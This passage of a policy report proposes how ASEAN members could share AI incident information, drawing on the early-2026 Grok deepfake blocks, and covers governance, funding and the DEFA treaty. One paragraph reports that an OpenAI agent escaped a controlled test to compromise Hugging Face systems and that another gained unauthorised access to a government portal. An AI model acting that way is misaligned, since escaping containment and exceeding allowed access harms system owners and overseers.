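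Access to Grok began to return on 1 February. In a letter to the minister, X had promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter enforcement and procedures for responding to incidents. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that the ministry would keep checking these measures and could block Grok again.

Malaysia's communications regulator, MCMC, wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January to demand technical protections, citing section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene content. In its replies, X relied mainly on users reporting bad images. MCMC decided that this did not address risks in Grok's design and blocked the tool from 11 January, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). It also appointed solicitors to take the companies to court, according to SoyaCincau's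 *MCMC to take legal action against X over Grok misuse* (2026). At a meeting on 21 January, X confirmed that it had put the required measures in place. MCMC lifted the block two days later, subject to monitoring, according to Wong's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026).

On 16 January the Philippines' ICT department asked the telecommunications regulator to block Grok within 24 hours under the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 (Newsbytes.PH, *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks*, 2026). Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* gives a second legal ground, the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, which Congress had replaced in 2022. X had announced worldwide limits on images that undress people only hours before the government confirmed its plan, but officials went ahead.

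Five days later, the government announced that it would lift the ban. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reports that xAI had pledged to disable features that could produce deepfakes and to exclude pornography. The changes were for the Philippine market, according to The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026). Several agencies first carried out a technical assessment, and a cybercrime official said they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied (Darang, *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions*, 2026).

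Singapore did not block Grok, but IMDA raised the matter with X, which has duties under the country's Code of Practice for Online Safety (Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore in talks with X*). MDDI (2026) said in a parliamentary answer that X had stopped Grok's account on its platform from producing images of women and children in revealing clothing. But The Star reported on 22 January that users could still generate images in the separate Grok app and on its website (*Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk’s Grok despite deepfake controversy*, 2026).

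### Four kinds of information

The network could handle at least four kinds of information, and each needs different treatment.

| | Who holds it | Who needs it | How soon | What disclosure could harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | Victims, police, hospitals, the company | Regulators wherever the product is available | Hours if the harm is spreading, otherwise days | Victims' privacy |
| Evaluation results | Testers and developers | Buyers and other testers | Before a purchase, or before a block ends | The test itself, if developers learn the questions |
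| Weaknesses in deployed systems | Whoever found the weakness | The developer first, then organisations using the system | At once for the developer; for others, when they can protect themselves | Users, if attackers copy the method |
| Patterns of misuse | Banks, phone companies, platforms, police | Their counterparts abroad | Hours or days, because criminals change methods | Investigations, and innocent customers whose details are in the data |

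The Grok case involved all four. Each fake image of a real person was an incident, and the Philippine assessment was an evaluation. The weakness was that Grok would undress people in photographs. There was also a pattern of misuse. Ashri (2026), in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* in the newspaper Kompas, reports that Reuters counted 102 attempts to alter photos with Grok in ten minutes on 2 January.

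By then the weakness was public, so hiding it protected nobody. But publishing a prompt that defeated X's new safeguards, before xAI had fixed the problem, would help people make more images.

Information about AI-assisted scams needs to be shared fastest. At their January meeting, ASEAN's digital ministers acknowledged that criminals were using AI to imitate voices and faces and to automate fraud (Hanoi Times, 2026). They also endorsed a Singapore-led guide that compares members' anti-scam policies (MDDI, *Singapore Contributes Regional Anti-Scam Guide and Enhanced Cable Guidelines*, 2026). Such a guide can improve the rules for phone companies, but if a bank in Bangkok recognises a cloned voice reading a particular script, a bank in Kuala Lumpur needs the script and the receiving account numbers the same day.

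### What a common channel might have changed

By 9 January, MCMC had two replies showing that X was relying on user reports. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and the Philippines a week later. With copies of those replies, both countries could have skipped the opening questions and demanded specific changes. They probably would not have acted much sooner, since the images were on a public platform and newspapers were already covering them.

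A channel would have helped more when the governments were deciding whether to restore access. Philippine officials said Grok would no longer allow any content manipulation, while Indonesia accepted limits on "certain features". Malaysia's announcement mentioned preventive measures without describing them. The blocks lasted about five days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. Nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the longer blocks had led to a safer product.

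The three regulators could have agreed on fifty requests to test Grok, using photographs of consenting adults, and run them on X, in the app and on the website. If Grok refused in Manila but complied in Jakarta, Indonesia would have had good reason to wait. Malaysia could also have checked the app and website before lifting its block. The three countries have more than 400 million people, so a joint list of demands would have been harder for X to ignore.

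In *Grok*, a commentary for Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, Trajano (2026) praises the three governments for acting early but warns that separate bans could leave people unprotected where safeguards are weakest. Trajano wants ASEAN members to agree on what they expect from providers, including risk assessments, safer design of image tools, quick removal of harmful content and contact with regulators before launch. Sharing information would give governments common evidence for negotiating those duties, but it would not create them.

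A channel for sharing information could not have recalled images already in circulation, forced xAI to answer, or made the blocks harder to evade. Marketing-Interactive reports that Malaysia's block relied on the domain name system, the internet's address book, and that users could easily get around it. Better information would not have removed differences in policy either, because Singapore knew about the images and still chose to negotiate.

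The region's digital ministers happened to be meeting in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January, according to ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), so they could have discussed Grok in person. If the scandal had broken in March, their next scheduled meeting would have been ten months away.

### The parts of a working system

#### A definition and a way to count

Members need to agree on what to report. Vietnam's law covers serious incidents, while the Expanded Guide's description might exclude near misses. The OECD's definitions would help because they separate an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to it. For example, a tool that can undress people in photos is a hazard, and it causes an incident once someone misuses it.

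Countries that agree on what an incident is could still count incidents differently. Grok's misuse could count as one incident, three national ones or thousands of separate images. The OECD's public incident monitor has at least four entries for the three countries' blocks on Grok. Indonesia's block appears twice, as *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Harmful Deepfake Content* (2026) and *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (2026), and Malaysia and the Philippines have separate entries. This is tolerable in a database for researchers, but a regulator who counted entries would overestimate the number of faulty products. ASEAN could open one numbered case for each product and problem and let every affected country add to it.

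#### A short form

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria, most of them optional. They cover the harm, the people affected, the industry, and technical details of the model and its data. MCMC could not have filled in many of the technical ones without xAI's help, and Timor-Leste may have only one official to complete the form. Eleven fields would be enough for a first report. The table shows what Malaysia might have sent on 11 January. The facts about Grok come from Bernama's report, but the severity, request and marking are invented.

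| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Case number and contact | Number from the secretariat; MCMC duty officer |
| Product and companies | Grok; X Corp. and xAI |
| What happened | Users made sexual images of real people without consent, including children |
| First known date | 3 January or earlier |
| People harmed | Number unknown |
| Severity | Highest |
| Certainty | Confirmed by the regulator |
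| Company's response | Relies on user reports; inadequate |
| Action taken | Temporary block on Grok |
| Help wanted | Copies of X's replies to other governments |
| Who may read it | Amber: the receiving regulators |

Where these fields overlap with the OECD's, ASEAN should use the same terms, so that officials don't have to rewrite a report before sending it outside the region.

#### Severity and deadlines

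Three levels would probably be enough. The highest would be for serious harm spreading across borders, which officials would report by phone within hours and on the form within a day. They could have 72 hours, Vietnam's limit for emergencies, to report serious harm confined to one country. They could send near misses and minor cases in a monthly batch.

The time limit for sending a notice should start when a regulator has good reason to believe the report, even if it doesn't have proof yet. Under that rule, Malaysia would have sent its first notice around 3 January, marked "unconfirmed", and updated it after each reply from X. False alarms would be more common, so the form needs an easy way to withdraw a notice.

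#### Contact points

WG-AI's members would not have been the right contacts for the Grok case. In Malaysia, MCMC and the Communications Ministry handled it, while the Digital Ministry leads the work on ASEAN AI Safe. In the Philippines, the ICT department, its cybercrime centre and the telecommunications regulator were all involved. Each member state should therefore name one office that must forward reports to the right agency, with a deputy and a phone number that is also answered at night.

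#### Confidentiality and onward use

Computer emergency teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour markings that show how widely recipients may share a message. Red information is for named individuals only. Amber information can go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it to protect themselves, while a stricter version of amber limits it to the organisation. Green information can go to the wider professional community, and information marked clear can be made public.

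In the Grok case, the fact that Malaysia had imposed a block would be marked clear, X's replies amber, and a prompt that still defeated the safeguards red. Members should not share the images themselves through the channel under any label. Police can exchange digital fingerprints of child abuse images, which let platforms find copies without anyone sending the images.

The colours don't specify what recipients may do with the information, such as whether Indonesia could use Malaysia's report in a prosecution or show it to X. A sensible rule would require the sender's permission for both, and prohibit any attempt to identify victims or punish the person who reported the problem. ASEAN could not enforce such a rule in court, so the sender's practical remedy would be to stop sending sensitive reports to a member that broke it.

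### The ASEAN Regional CERT

ASEAN already exchanges warnings about cyberattacks through the ASEAN Regional CERT, or computer emergency response team. Singapore opened the team's facility in October 2024 and agreed to fund it with about $10 million over ten years. The regional team helps national teams share information, keep in contact and train, while each country still responds to its own attacks. The national teams have also held a yearly joint drill since 2006, which gives them a chance to find outdated contacts before an emergency.

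The CERT's results are difficult to assess because ASEAN does not appear to publish how many warnings pass through its information-sharing platform, how quickly members respond or whether a warning has prevented an attack. Joining the platform requires little of a government, so full membership is weak evidence that members share anything sensitive. The ministers in Hanoi wanted the CERT to have a stronger role, according to Hanoi Times.

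Part of the CERT's method would transfer well to AI. If a hospital's chatbot leaks passwords, the national CERT is the obvious office to call. The Grok case was harder because Grok was producing images its users had asked for. A CERT can usually tell organisations to install a software update, but only xAI could change Grok, and the useful information was mostly about the law and the company's promises. ASEAN AI Safe could report security flaws to the CERT and keep its own list of regulators to contact about other harms. It should copy the CERT's drills regardless.

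Responsibility for scams is also hard to divide. In 2024 ASEAN gave its new anti-scam working group the job of sharing "information about policies and best practices" and supporting enforcement. If the bank in Bangkok reports a cloned voice, its message might belong with that group, the CERT or the network, but the bank should have to report it only once.

### Reasons to withhold information

X might have written a less candid letter to Indonesia's minister if it had expected ten other governments to read it. Companies have legitimate secrets, such as how their filters work, and publishing those details could help people evade the filters. Regulators can avoid much of the conflict between sharing information and protecting secrets by sharing what a product did in a test but not how the company built it. They should be less willing to keep companies' promises secret, because people cannot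 judge whether X kept a promise they have never seen.

National security is a harder obstacle. A government may not want its neighbours to know that an AI system at a port or power company has a serious flaw. The network could accept a warning that names the product and the precaution but omits where the flaw was found. It would probably have to leave out military systems.

Governments may also fear embarrassment, particularly when the failure is in a public service. According to MDDI, Singapore's police had received no reports about AI-generated intimate images on Grok as of January 2026. There may still have been victims, since people may not know that an image exists or may be ashamed to go to the police. If ASEAN ranked members by number of reports, countries where victims came forward would look worst. Publishing regional totals and lessons from cases without naming the country would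 reduce governments' incentive to stay silent.

Some members still lack a general data protection law, which limits what the others can safely send them. Victims should not have to worry about who can open their files in another country. The form above needs no names or photographs, so the network could do most of its work without handling personal data.

Critics have good reason to worry about political misuse. Ashri reports that Musk called attempts to block Grok or X censorship, which is a poor defence of a tool that people used to sexualise children. But the Indonesian regulation behind the order also covers material that causes public unrest, a category that officials could stretch to include criticism. Ashri notes that President Prabowo has been the subject of deepfakes. A fake video of him promoting an investment scheme would belong in the system because people could lose money, but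 a satirical one would not. Reports should have to identify a harm such as fraud, sexual abuse or physical danger, and offence to a government should not count. Recipients should remain free not to act on a report.

### A crisis channel for ASEAN

Monthly batches and 72-hour deadlines would be too slow if an AI system were attacking computers in several countries. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel on AI (CNA, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). In early October, Phar and Li argued in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) that this channel would manage crises between the two powers but would not protect Southeast Asia from the collateral damage of advanced AI.

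Two days before CNA's report, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean senior minister of state, made a broader case for communication at a forum on business with China. He said countries could regulate AI differently and still find "enough common ground around evaluation, safeguards, incident reporting and communication". He wanted agreements on reporting so that countries could learn from serious failures, and communication channels that stayed open even when competition was intense. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, describes the speech alongside recent incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. In another, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal.

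If a similar agent broke into a hospital network in Thailand, American officials might learn of it from the developer, but a channel to Beijing would give them no particular reason to call Bangkok. Phar and Li are right that ASEAN cannot count on hearing about such a crisis from the United States or China.

A hotline among ASEAN members alone would be of limited use, because officials at both ends might know little about what a foreign-built agent was doing or how to stop it. The channel would also need contacts at the main developers and in Washington and Beijing. It would be most useful for letting any of these contacts reach all eleven members with one call, and for letting a member that noticed an attack quickly find out whether its neighbours had seen the same thing.

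The Grok case would not have justified using the crisis line. The abuse was serious, but regulators had days to act, and officials who receive emergency calls about less urgent cases may start to ignore them. Members could reserve the line for harm that is likely to spread within hours and test it with unannounced calls at night. ASEAN could then identify which of the eleven offices fail to answer within an hour and fix the problem before an emergency.

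## How the network could be organised, funded and governed

Someone would have to manage a regional benchmark and a common incident form, pay for them and decide who may see the results. Ministers could give the work to a permanent office in Kuala Lumpur, to WG-AI or to a temporary team. Most of these choices are still open because the Declaration makes the network voluntary and lets ministers decide the future of its secretariat.

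### Two proposals from 2025

Chua and colleagues, writing for the non-profit AI Safety Asia and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a taskforce on frontier AI and catastrophic risks. It would run emergency exercises, follow developments in AI agents and issue regional risk assessments. It would also help members agree on common positions for global negotiations and assemble experts to represent the region in the bodies that write technical standards.

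The taskforce could sit inside WG-AI or report directly to ADGSOM or the ministers. After a review period, it would close or merge into WG-AI unless members renewed it by consensus. This would prevent the taskforce from continuing by default if it wasn't useful. But a single government could also end a useful taskforce by withholding consent, and good engineers may not want a job that could end that way.

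ISIS Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, preferred a permanent network built in three phases. Members would first agree on definitions, guidelines and ways to assess risk. They would then train people and run pilot projects, and finally set up the network, which would include groups outside government. It would research tools for detecting bias and ways to make algorithms more transparent.

The proposals differ on which risks to address, how long the body should last and who should lead it. Chua and colleagues concentrate on frontier risks because they think ASEAN has neglected them, while ISIS Malaysia is mostly concerned with bias, privacy and identity theft. The proposed taskforce would answer to existing committees, including the one Singapore chairs. ISIS Malaysia expected Malaysia's National AI Office to lead, but only after it had strengthened its own frameworks and expertise.

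A good argument for handling catastrophic risks regionally is that Laos and Timor-Leste cannot each employ a biosecurity specialist. But a regional taskforce would still need to find specialists, and without them it could run exercises but not test models. In a survey that accompanied AI Safety Asia's roundtables, nearly 70% of participants wanted governments to focus on societal risks rather than catastrophic ones.

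The network would do better to start with ISIS Malaysia's second phase, because ASEAN's guides and the OECD already supply most of the definitions the first phase would produce. A pilot project would quickly expose any that didn't work.

### Three older bodies

Ministers can also learn from existing regional bodies. The AHA Centre in Jakarta coordinates disaster relief among ASEAN members. AMRO, the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office in Singapore, monitors the economies of China, Japan and South Korea as well as ASEAN members, so it is not strictly an ASEAN body. ISIS Malaysia's example is the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR), which it credits with some success in bringing together government and civil society views.

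| | AHA Centre | AMRO | AICHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Agreement that foreign ministers signed in 2011 | Singaporean company in 2011; treaty in force in 2016 | Terms of reference under the ASEAN Charter, 2009 |
| Money | Equal contributions from members; partners pay for many projects | Mostly China, Japan and South Korea | Small contributions from members; project grants |
| Staff | A few dozen | Several dozen, many of them economists | Relies on the ASEAN Secretariat |
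| Main strength | Offers a service that members request | Permanent professional staff | Regular access to governments |
| Main limit | Needs the consent of the country hit by the disaster | Depends on its three largest funders | Cannot investigate complaints |

AMRO is the most useful precedent for a network that still has no office. Its members registered it as a company limited by guarantee, a form common among non-profit organisations, and it hired economists while governments negotiated a treaty. The treaty took almost five more years to enter into force. Malaysia could register the network as a similar company under its own law and have engineers at work within months.

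The AHA Centre took longer to set up. Members signed a disaster treaty in 2005 and the agreement creating the centre in 2011. But its job is easy to understand, because it tracks disasters, keeps relief supplies in a warehouse and sends assessment teams. After the 2018 Sulawesi earthquake, Indonesia used it to help coordinate foreign aid. Partners also find it easy to support. At the November 2026 summit, India and ASEAN agreed to train disaster officials partly through the centre's programmes, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026).

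AI failures may not prompt requests for help the way disasters do. An earthquake is obvious to everyone, but a chatbot can give bad advice in Lao for months before anyone notices. As well as a telephone number for requests, the network would need its own testing programme to find problems before hospitals know to ask for help.

AICHR is a weaker model for the network than ISIS Malaysia suggests. Governments appoint its members and can replace them, and its decisions require consensus. A few governments have chosen academics or activists, but civil society groups have no seats of their own. If the network copied this arrangement, a patients' association could attend a workshop but have no say in which chatbots the network tested.

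The three bodies do such different jobs that comparing them can't show which design works best. Their experience does show that an office can start before its treaty is in force, and that members accept a regional body more readily when it offers a service than when it judges them.

### What DEFA could add

A treaty would give the network a firmer basis than a declaration. ASEAN has just signed a treaty that mentions AI, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), but what it requires on AI is not yet known. 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, said that the text, start date and ratification procedure were still unpublished on 15 November, the day after the signing. The text appears to have remained unpublished in early December.

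Official summaries of the Digital Economy Framework Agreement are short. ASEAN's (2026) statement on the end of the negotiations names AI as an example of the "emerging technologies" that the agreement covers. Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, lists emerging technologies among the areas of cooperation and links them to innovation. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, writes of "common rules" on subjects that include AI, which sounds stronger than cooperation. But a binding treaty can still contain articles that commit governments only to cooperate or make an effort.

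An earlier agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore is a likely guide to DEFA's wording on AI. Its AI article commits the parties to "endeavour" to promote ethical governance frameworks. If DEFA's wording is similar, officials could cite DEFA when asking for a budget, but no member would have to fund a test or report an incident. Before the negotiations ended, *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from ERIA, an economic research institute in Jakarta, proposed writing AI commitments into DEFA. The summaries don't show how far negotiators went in doing so. The trade association techUK said in June that members had kept considerable "policy space", according to Wired-Gov.

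#### When it enters into force

Some reports give the start as "early 2027", which is hard to reconcile with others that put it 180 days after signing, or 13 May 2027 if counted from 14 November 2026. Cepeda attributes the 180 days to Singapore's trade ministry, and Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, gives the same period. "Early 2027" may be a loose description of the May date, or it may come from the target for the first projects, which Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, wants ready when the agreement takes effect.

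The May date is the most specific official one, but it could slip. According to VCCI's *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*, members are expected to ratify the agreement after signing it. A year before the signing, JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025) estimated that the agreement would enter into force 12 to 18 months after it was signed, which would mean between November 2027 and May 2028. But Newsbytes.PH (2026) reported that members were expected to start their domestic procedures before signing, which would save time.

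The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) may be slow to enter into force, as earlier ASEAN agreements were. ASEAN's 2009 agreement on trade in goods gave members 180 days to complete their procedures but took nearly 15 months to enter into force. The electronic commerce agreement that DEFA replaces took almost three years. Members signed an upgrade of the goods agreement in October 2025, and TechNode Global reports that ministers were still looking for ways to speed up its entry into force the following spring.

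#### Using it for the network

DEFA's most useful feature may be its flexibility. Gan said countries can start an initiative when they are ready and let others join later. If this provision extends to AI, Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam could agree to accept one another's security tests without waiting for the other eight governments. The body that oversees DEFA could also ask the network to write the testing methods.

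A trade agreement suits the testing of medical chatbots and credit models fairly well, because companies sell them across borders and repeating tests in each country costs money, but it does not suit tests of whether AI models can help people with biological weapons. Trade ministers would also have to share control with the digital ministers responsible for the network. Digital trade agreements often restrict governments' power to demand a company's source code, so officials should check whether the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) has such a clause and whether it makes an exception for safety inspections.

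Ministers therefore shouldn't wait for DEFA. They could approve terms of reference in January, setting out the network's tasks and powers, and link the network to the treaty later.

### Membership, votes and powers

All eleven members should belong to the network, but not every member needs to join every project. Chua and colleagues suggest "ASEAN Minus X" as a fallback that would let early adopters go ahead. Voluntary work doesn't need this formula, because if Thailand and Laos test a chatbot together, they don't bind anyone else. The formula would matter if some members accepted duties such as compulsory incident reports. Its two conditions could then be a problem, because it requires every member's prior consent and applies only to economic commitments.

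Consensus is reasonable for the network's mandate, its budget and the choice of director, but it would be a poor way to decide technical details, such as which questions belong in a Khmer benchmark. The governing council could approve a programme once a year and leave the director to carry it out. If members failed to agree on a new budget, the old one should continue, so that a government could block an expansion but could not close the office by refusing to sign.

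The secretariat cannot realistically expect to compel companies or ministries to cooperate, so its most important power would be to publish its findings. If it found that a chatbot missed 20% of emergencies described in Lao, for example, it could give the supplier and Laos's health ministry ten working days to point out factual errors, then publish the result even if they objected. The report should name the product and its version but avoid ranking governments, because ranking them would revive the objection about interference in members' internal affairs.

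Some governments will still want a veto over results that embarrass them. Without a right to publish, the network could only give private advice. That would help the ministry that received it, but a hospital in a neighbouring country might buy the same product without knowing the results.

### Scientists, companies and civil society

A small scientific panel could protect the testers from pressure. Its members would serve fixed terms, approve methods and have the right to publish a dissent if the council changed a result. AMRO has an outside advisory panel for its economists. The network's panel would need people who know the region's languages and medicine as well as machine learning.

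Companies should be able to comment on a test's methods and provide access to their models, but they should not vote or see the secret questions. The network should refuse money from developers whose products it tests. Chua and colleagues recommend that national governments write conflict-of-interest policies and open clear channels for industry and civil society to comment. Both ideas suit the network. Under such a policy, a specialist who advises an AI company could still explain how agents work but would leave the room when the panel discussed that company's model.

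ISIS Malaysia's plan gives civil society a permanent role only in the last phase, when officials would already have settled the definitions and run the pilots. It would be better to give patients' groups, consumer associations and universities seats on an advisory group from the start, with the right to propose tests and receive a written answer. The network should pay their travel costs, or only organisations from Singapore and Kuala Lumpur will come regularly.

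### Who pays

Chua and colleagues propose funding their taskforce through existing ASEAN cooperation programmes, such as a Japanese fund for ASEAN integration and the EU's Global Gateway. This could be quick and would spare poorer members the expense, but a donor's priorities can change. Soon after USAID financed the Roadmap, Chua and colleagues warned that cuts at the agency had made future American digital projects with ASEAN uncertain.

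ASEAN cannot afford to copy Britain, which reportedly planned to spend £100 million on AI safety research by 2030. A budget of $800,000 a year for the network would be roughly a ninth of the average annual grant to Singapore's Digital Trust Centre.

If members split $800,000 equally, as they do the ASEAN Secretariat's budget, each would pay about $73,000, which might be enough to employ several officials in Timor-Leste. A low equal fee with larger voluntary contributions would be fairer, but it would raise the question of what the larger contributors get in return.

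AMRO's experience is a warning for the network. China, Japan and South Korea provide most of AMRO's money, and every director up to 2025 came from China or Japan. Those two countries split the first director's term, a compromise that let rivals support the same office but left the ten ASEAN members of the time without the top job.

### Outside partners and rivalry

Japan has made the most specific public commitments. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026) promises cooperation on a partnership programme for ASEAN AI Safe that "focuses on capacity building". The statement puts testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods under WG-AI, through a separate programme on governance and safety testing. If Japan divides its funding the same way, the network will run courses while WG-AI oversees the technical work.

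The statement also ties cooperation to Japan's preferred international framework, the Hiroshima Process, an initiative for developers of advanced AI that Japan started as G7 chair in 2023. Officials would compare the Expanded Guide with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. This could reduce paperwork for companies. ASEAN would be wise to make similar comparisons with Chinese and European rules, so that one partner's document does not become the default.

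China's offers have been broader. Chua and colleagues report that it pledged support for joint infrastructure, capacity building and regional governance principles, and that it was working with ASEAN on a guide to cross-border data flows and an action plan for 2026 to 2030. China made these offers to ASEAN as a whole, before the network existed. Malaysia's call in November for closer cooperation with China on safeguards could lead to a more specific offer. The United States does not appear to have announced support for the network, although American companies build many of the models it would test.

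Governments may see technical help as political. Chua and colleagues observe that people tend to see Japanese and South Korean projects as counterweights to China, and China's projects as part of its competition with other powers. They recommend agreements with the international network of safety institutes now called NAAIMES, India's AI safety institute, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, a consortium. These three groups had little contact with one another in 2025, and Chua and colleagues think ASEAN could connect them.

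That role is attractive, and sharing methods for testing models in Burmese or Malay would not threaten anyone's security. The role becomes much harder when it involves confidential material. An American developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model will want to know whether the results could reach a Chinese competitor, and a Chinese developer will have the same worry about American competitors. If a new office promised each developer more secrecy than its eleven members would accept, it could lose both developers.

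#### How one-sided access could distort results

Suppose a Chinese company gives the network free servers and full access to its model, while an American company allows only ordinary paid use. After three months, testers have found twelve serious faults in the Chinese model and three in the American one. The Chinese model may be less safe, or the extra access may have let testers examine it more thoroughly. A ministry that judged the models by these totals would penalise the company that cooperated more.

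The network could publish only comparisons based on tests run on every model under the same conditions. It would report faults found through special access to a model separately and give the developer time to fix them. Secret test questions should stay on computers that the network owns, because a company that supplied the servers might be able to read them.

Funding can make governments doubt the network's findings even when they are correct. If Japan paid for most of the network's office and the network then advised hospitals against using a Chinese chatbot, Cambodia might suspect a political motive. A limit on each partner's share of the funding, published accounts and a ban on donors choosing which models to test would let a sceptical government check the work for itself, though they would not remove every suspicion.

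Secrecy agreements are the more serious problem. If a developer showed the network a dangerous flaw and barred it from warning Vietnam, members would have good reason to distrust the network. The network should refuse any access agreement that stops it from giving members a basic warning about serious danger. Some developers will then decline to give it access, and testing before release would have to remain with Singapore and its partners abroad.

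### Three objections

The simplest objection is that the network will hold meetings and do little practical work. ASEAN's record gives this some support, since the bloc produced two guides and a roadmap before any regional test. The AHA Centre shows that members will let a regional office do practical work, which partly answers the objection, but the centre had a treaty behind it and provided a service that governments urgently needed. The objection will be correct if the network opens with only a director and a calendar of workshops, but it will look much weaker if hospitals can consult a published Khmer test within a year.

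A more specific complaint is that the network will duplicate WG-AI's work. Leaving policy to WG-AI and technical work to the network would avoid this, but the statement with Japan assigns the testing programme to WG-AI. If ministers are unwilling to transfer that programme to the network, they should employ two or three engineers under WG-AI instead of paying for another council.

The objection about domination is harder to answer because Singapore will chair both ASEAN and WG-AI in 2027, and Malaysia will host the secretariat. Chua and colleagues defend a "lead-and-leverage" model, in which countries with more capacity do the research and others adopt what works without paying the early costs. They name Thailand and the Philippines as possible leaders alongside Singapore.

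Sharing research is efficient when every member needs the same thing. A method for detecting hidden instructions in a web page will be as useful in Vientiane as in Singapore. But a researcher in Singapore has less reason to spend a year on Lao medical vocabulary. Laos's vote does not solve this problem, because consensus lets it block a programme but not get one started. Reserving part of the budget for languages without a benchmark would help Laos more than another committee seat.

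Giving Singapore and Malaysia some influence is a fair exchange for their money and staff. The other members can limit that influence by choosing the director through open competition, publishing the software so that anyone can adapt it, and having people in at least two other countries recheck a sample of each test's grades.

### A minimum workable design

The network might be able to do useful work in its first year with six employees: a director, two test engineers, a statistician, a coordinator for language work and an officer for incident reports. It would begin with the Khmer and Lao medical benchmark and the short incident form. The figures below are invented to illustrate that such an office need not be expensive.

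| Yearly cost | | Yearly income | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six staff, at an average of $80,000 | $480,000 | Equal fee of $20,000 from each of eleven members | $220,000 |
| Writing and grading questions | $100,000 | Extra contribution from Malaysia as host | $200,000 |
| Model use and computers | $60,000 | Extra contribution from Singapore | $140,000 |
| Travel, meetings and translation | $100,000 | Outside partners, each limited to $120,000 | $240,000 |
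| Legal advice, audit and security | $60,000 | | |
| **Total** | **$800,000** | **Total** | **$800,000** |

Testing ten chatbots in Khmer and Lao every three months, with 457 prompts per language and two graders paid $18 an hour, would use about $44,000 of the grading budget. Most of the money would go to people who can design the tests and explain the results. The total is less than the roughly $1 million a year that Singapore agreed to spend on the regional CERT.

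Members would supply 70% of the income. If the largest outside partner left, the office would lose funding equivalent to one and a half posts but could continue. Losing Malaysia's contribution would be much worse, so Malaysia, as host, should commit its share for at least three years.

The rules could fit on two pages:

- Ministers approve terms of reference in January 2027, and Malaysia registers a non-profit company to employ the staff.
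- The council sets the budget and yearly programme by consensus. Last year's budget continues if it cannot agree.
- The director runs the approved tests and publishes the results after a short period for corrections.
- A scientific panel approves the methods, and an advisory group from outside government can propose tests.
- WG-AI keeps responsibility for policy and receives every report.
- After three years, outside reviewers assess the work. The network closes only if the council agrees to close it.

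The last rule reverses the default in Chua and colleagues' proposal. It would protect staff from a single government's veto, but it could also keep a mediocre office open. Publishing the review would give members some reason to fix or close an office that had achieved little.

This design assumes that Malaysia will pay for the office it has offered to host, and that Singapore will help finance that office without controlling it. It also assumes that ordinary paid access to AI models is enough for the first tests, and that the network can find Lao and Khmer speakers with medical knowledge. Since $18 an hour has not been enough to attract qualified annotators in Laos or Cambodia, the coordinator may need to recruit through hospitals and universities and pay doctors considerably more.

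The least certain assumption is that all eleven governments will let the office publish without their approval. If one refuses, the others could run the benchmark as a joint project between their own institutions, publish it under those institutions' names and offer the questions to the network later.
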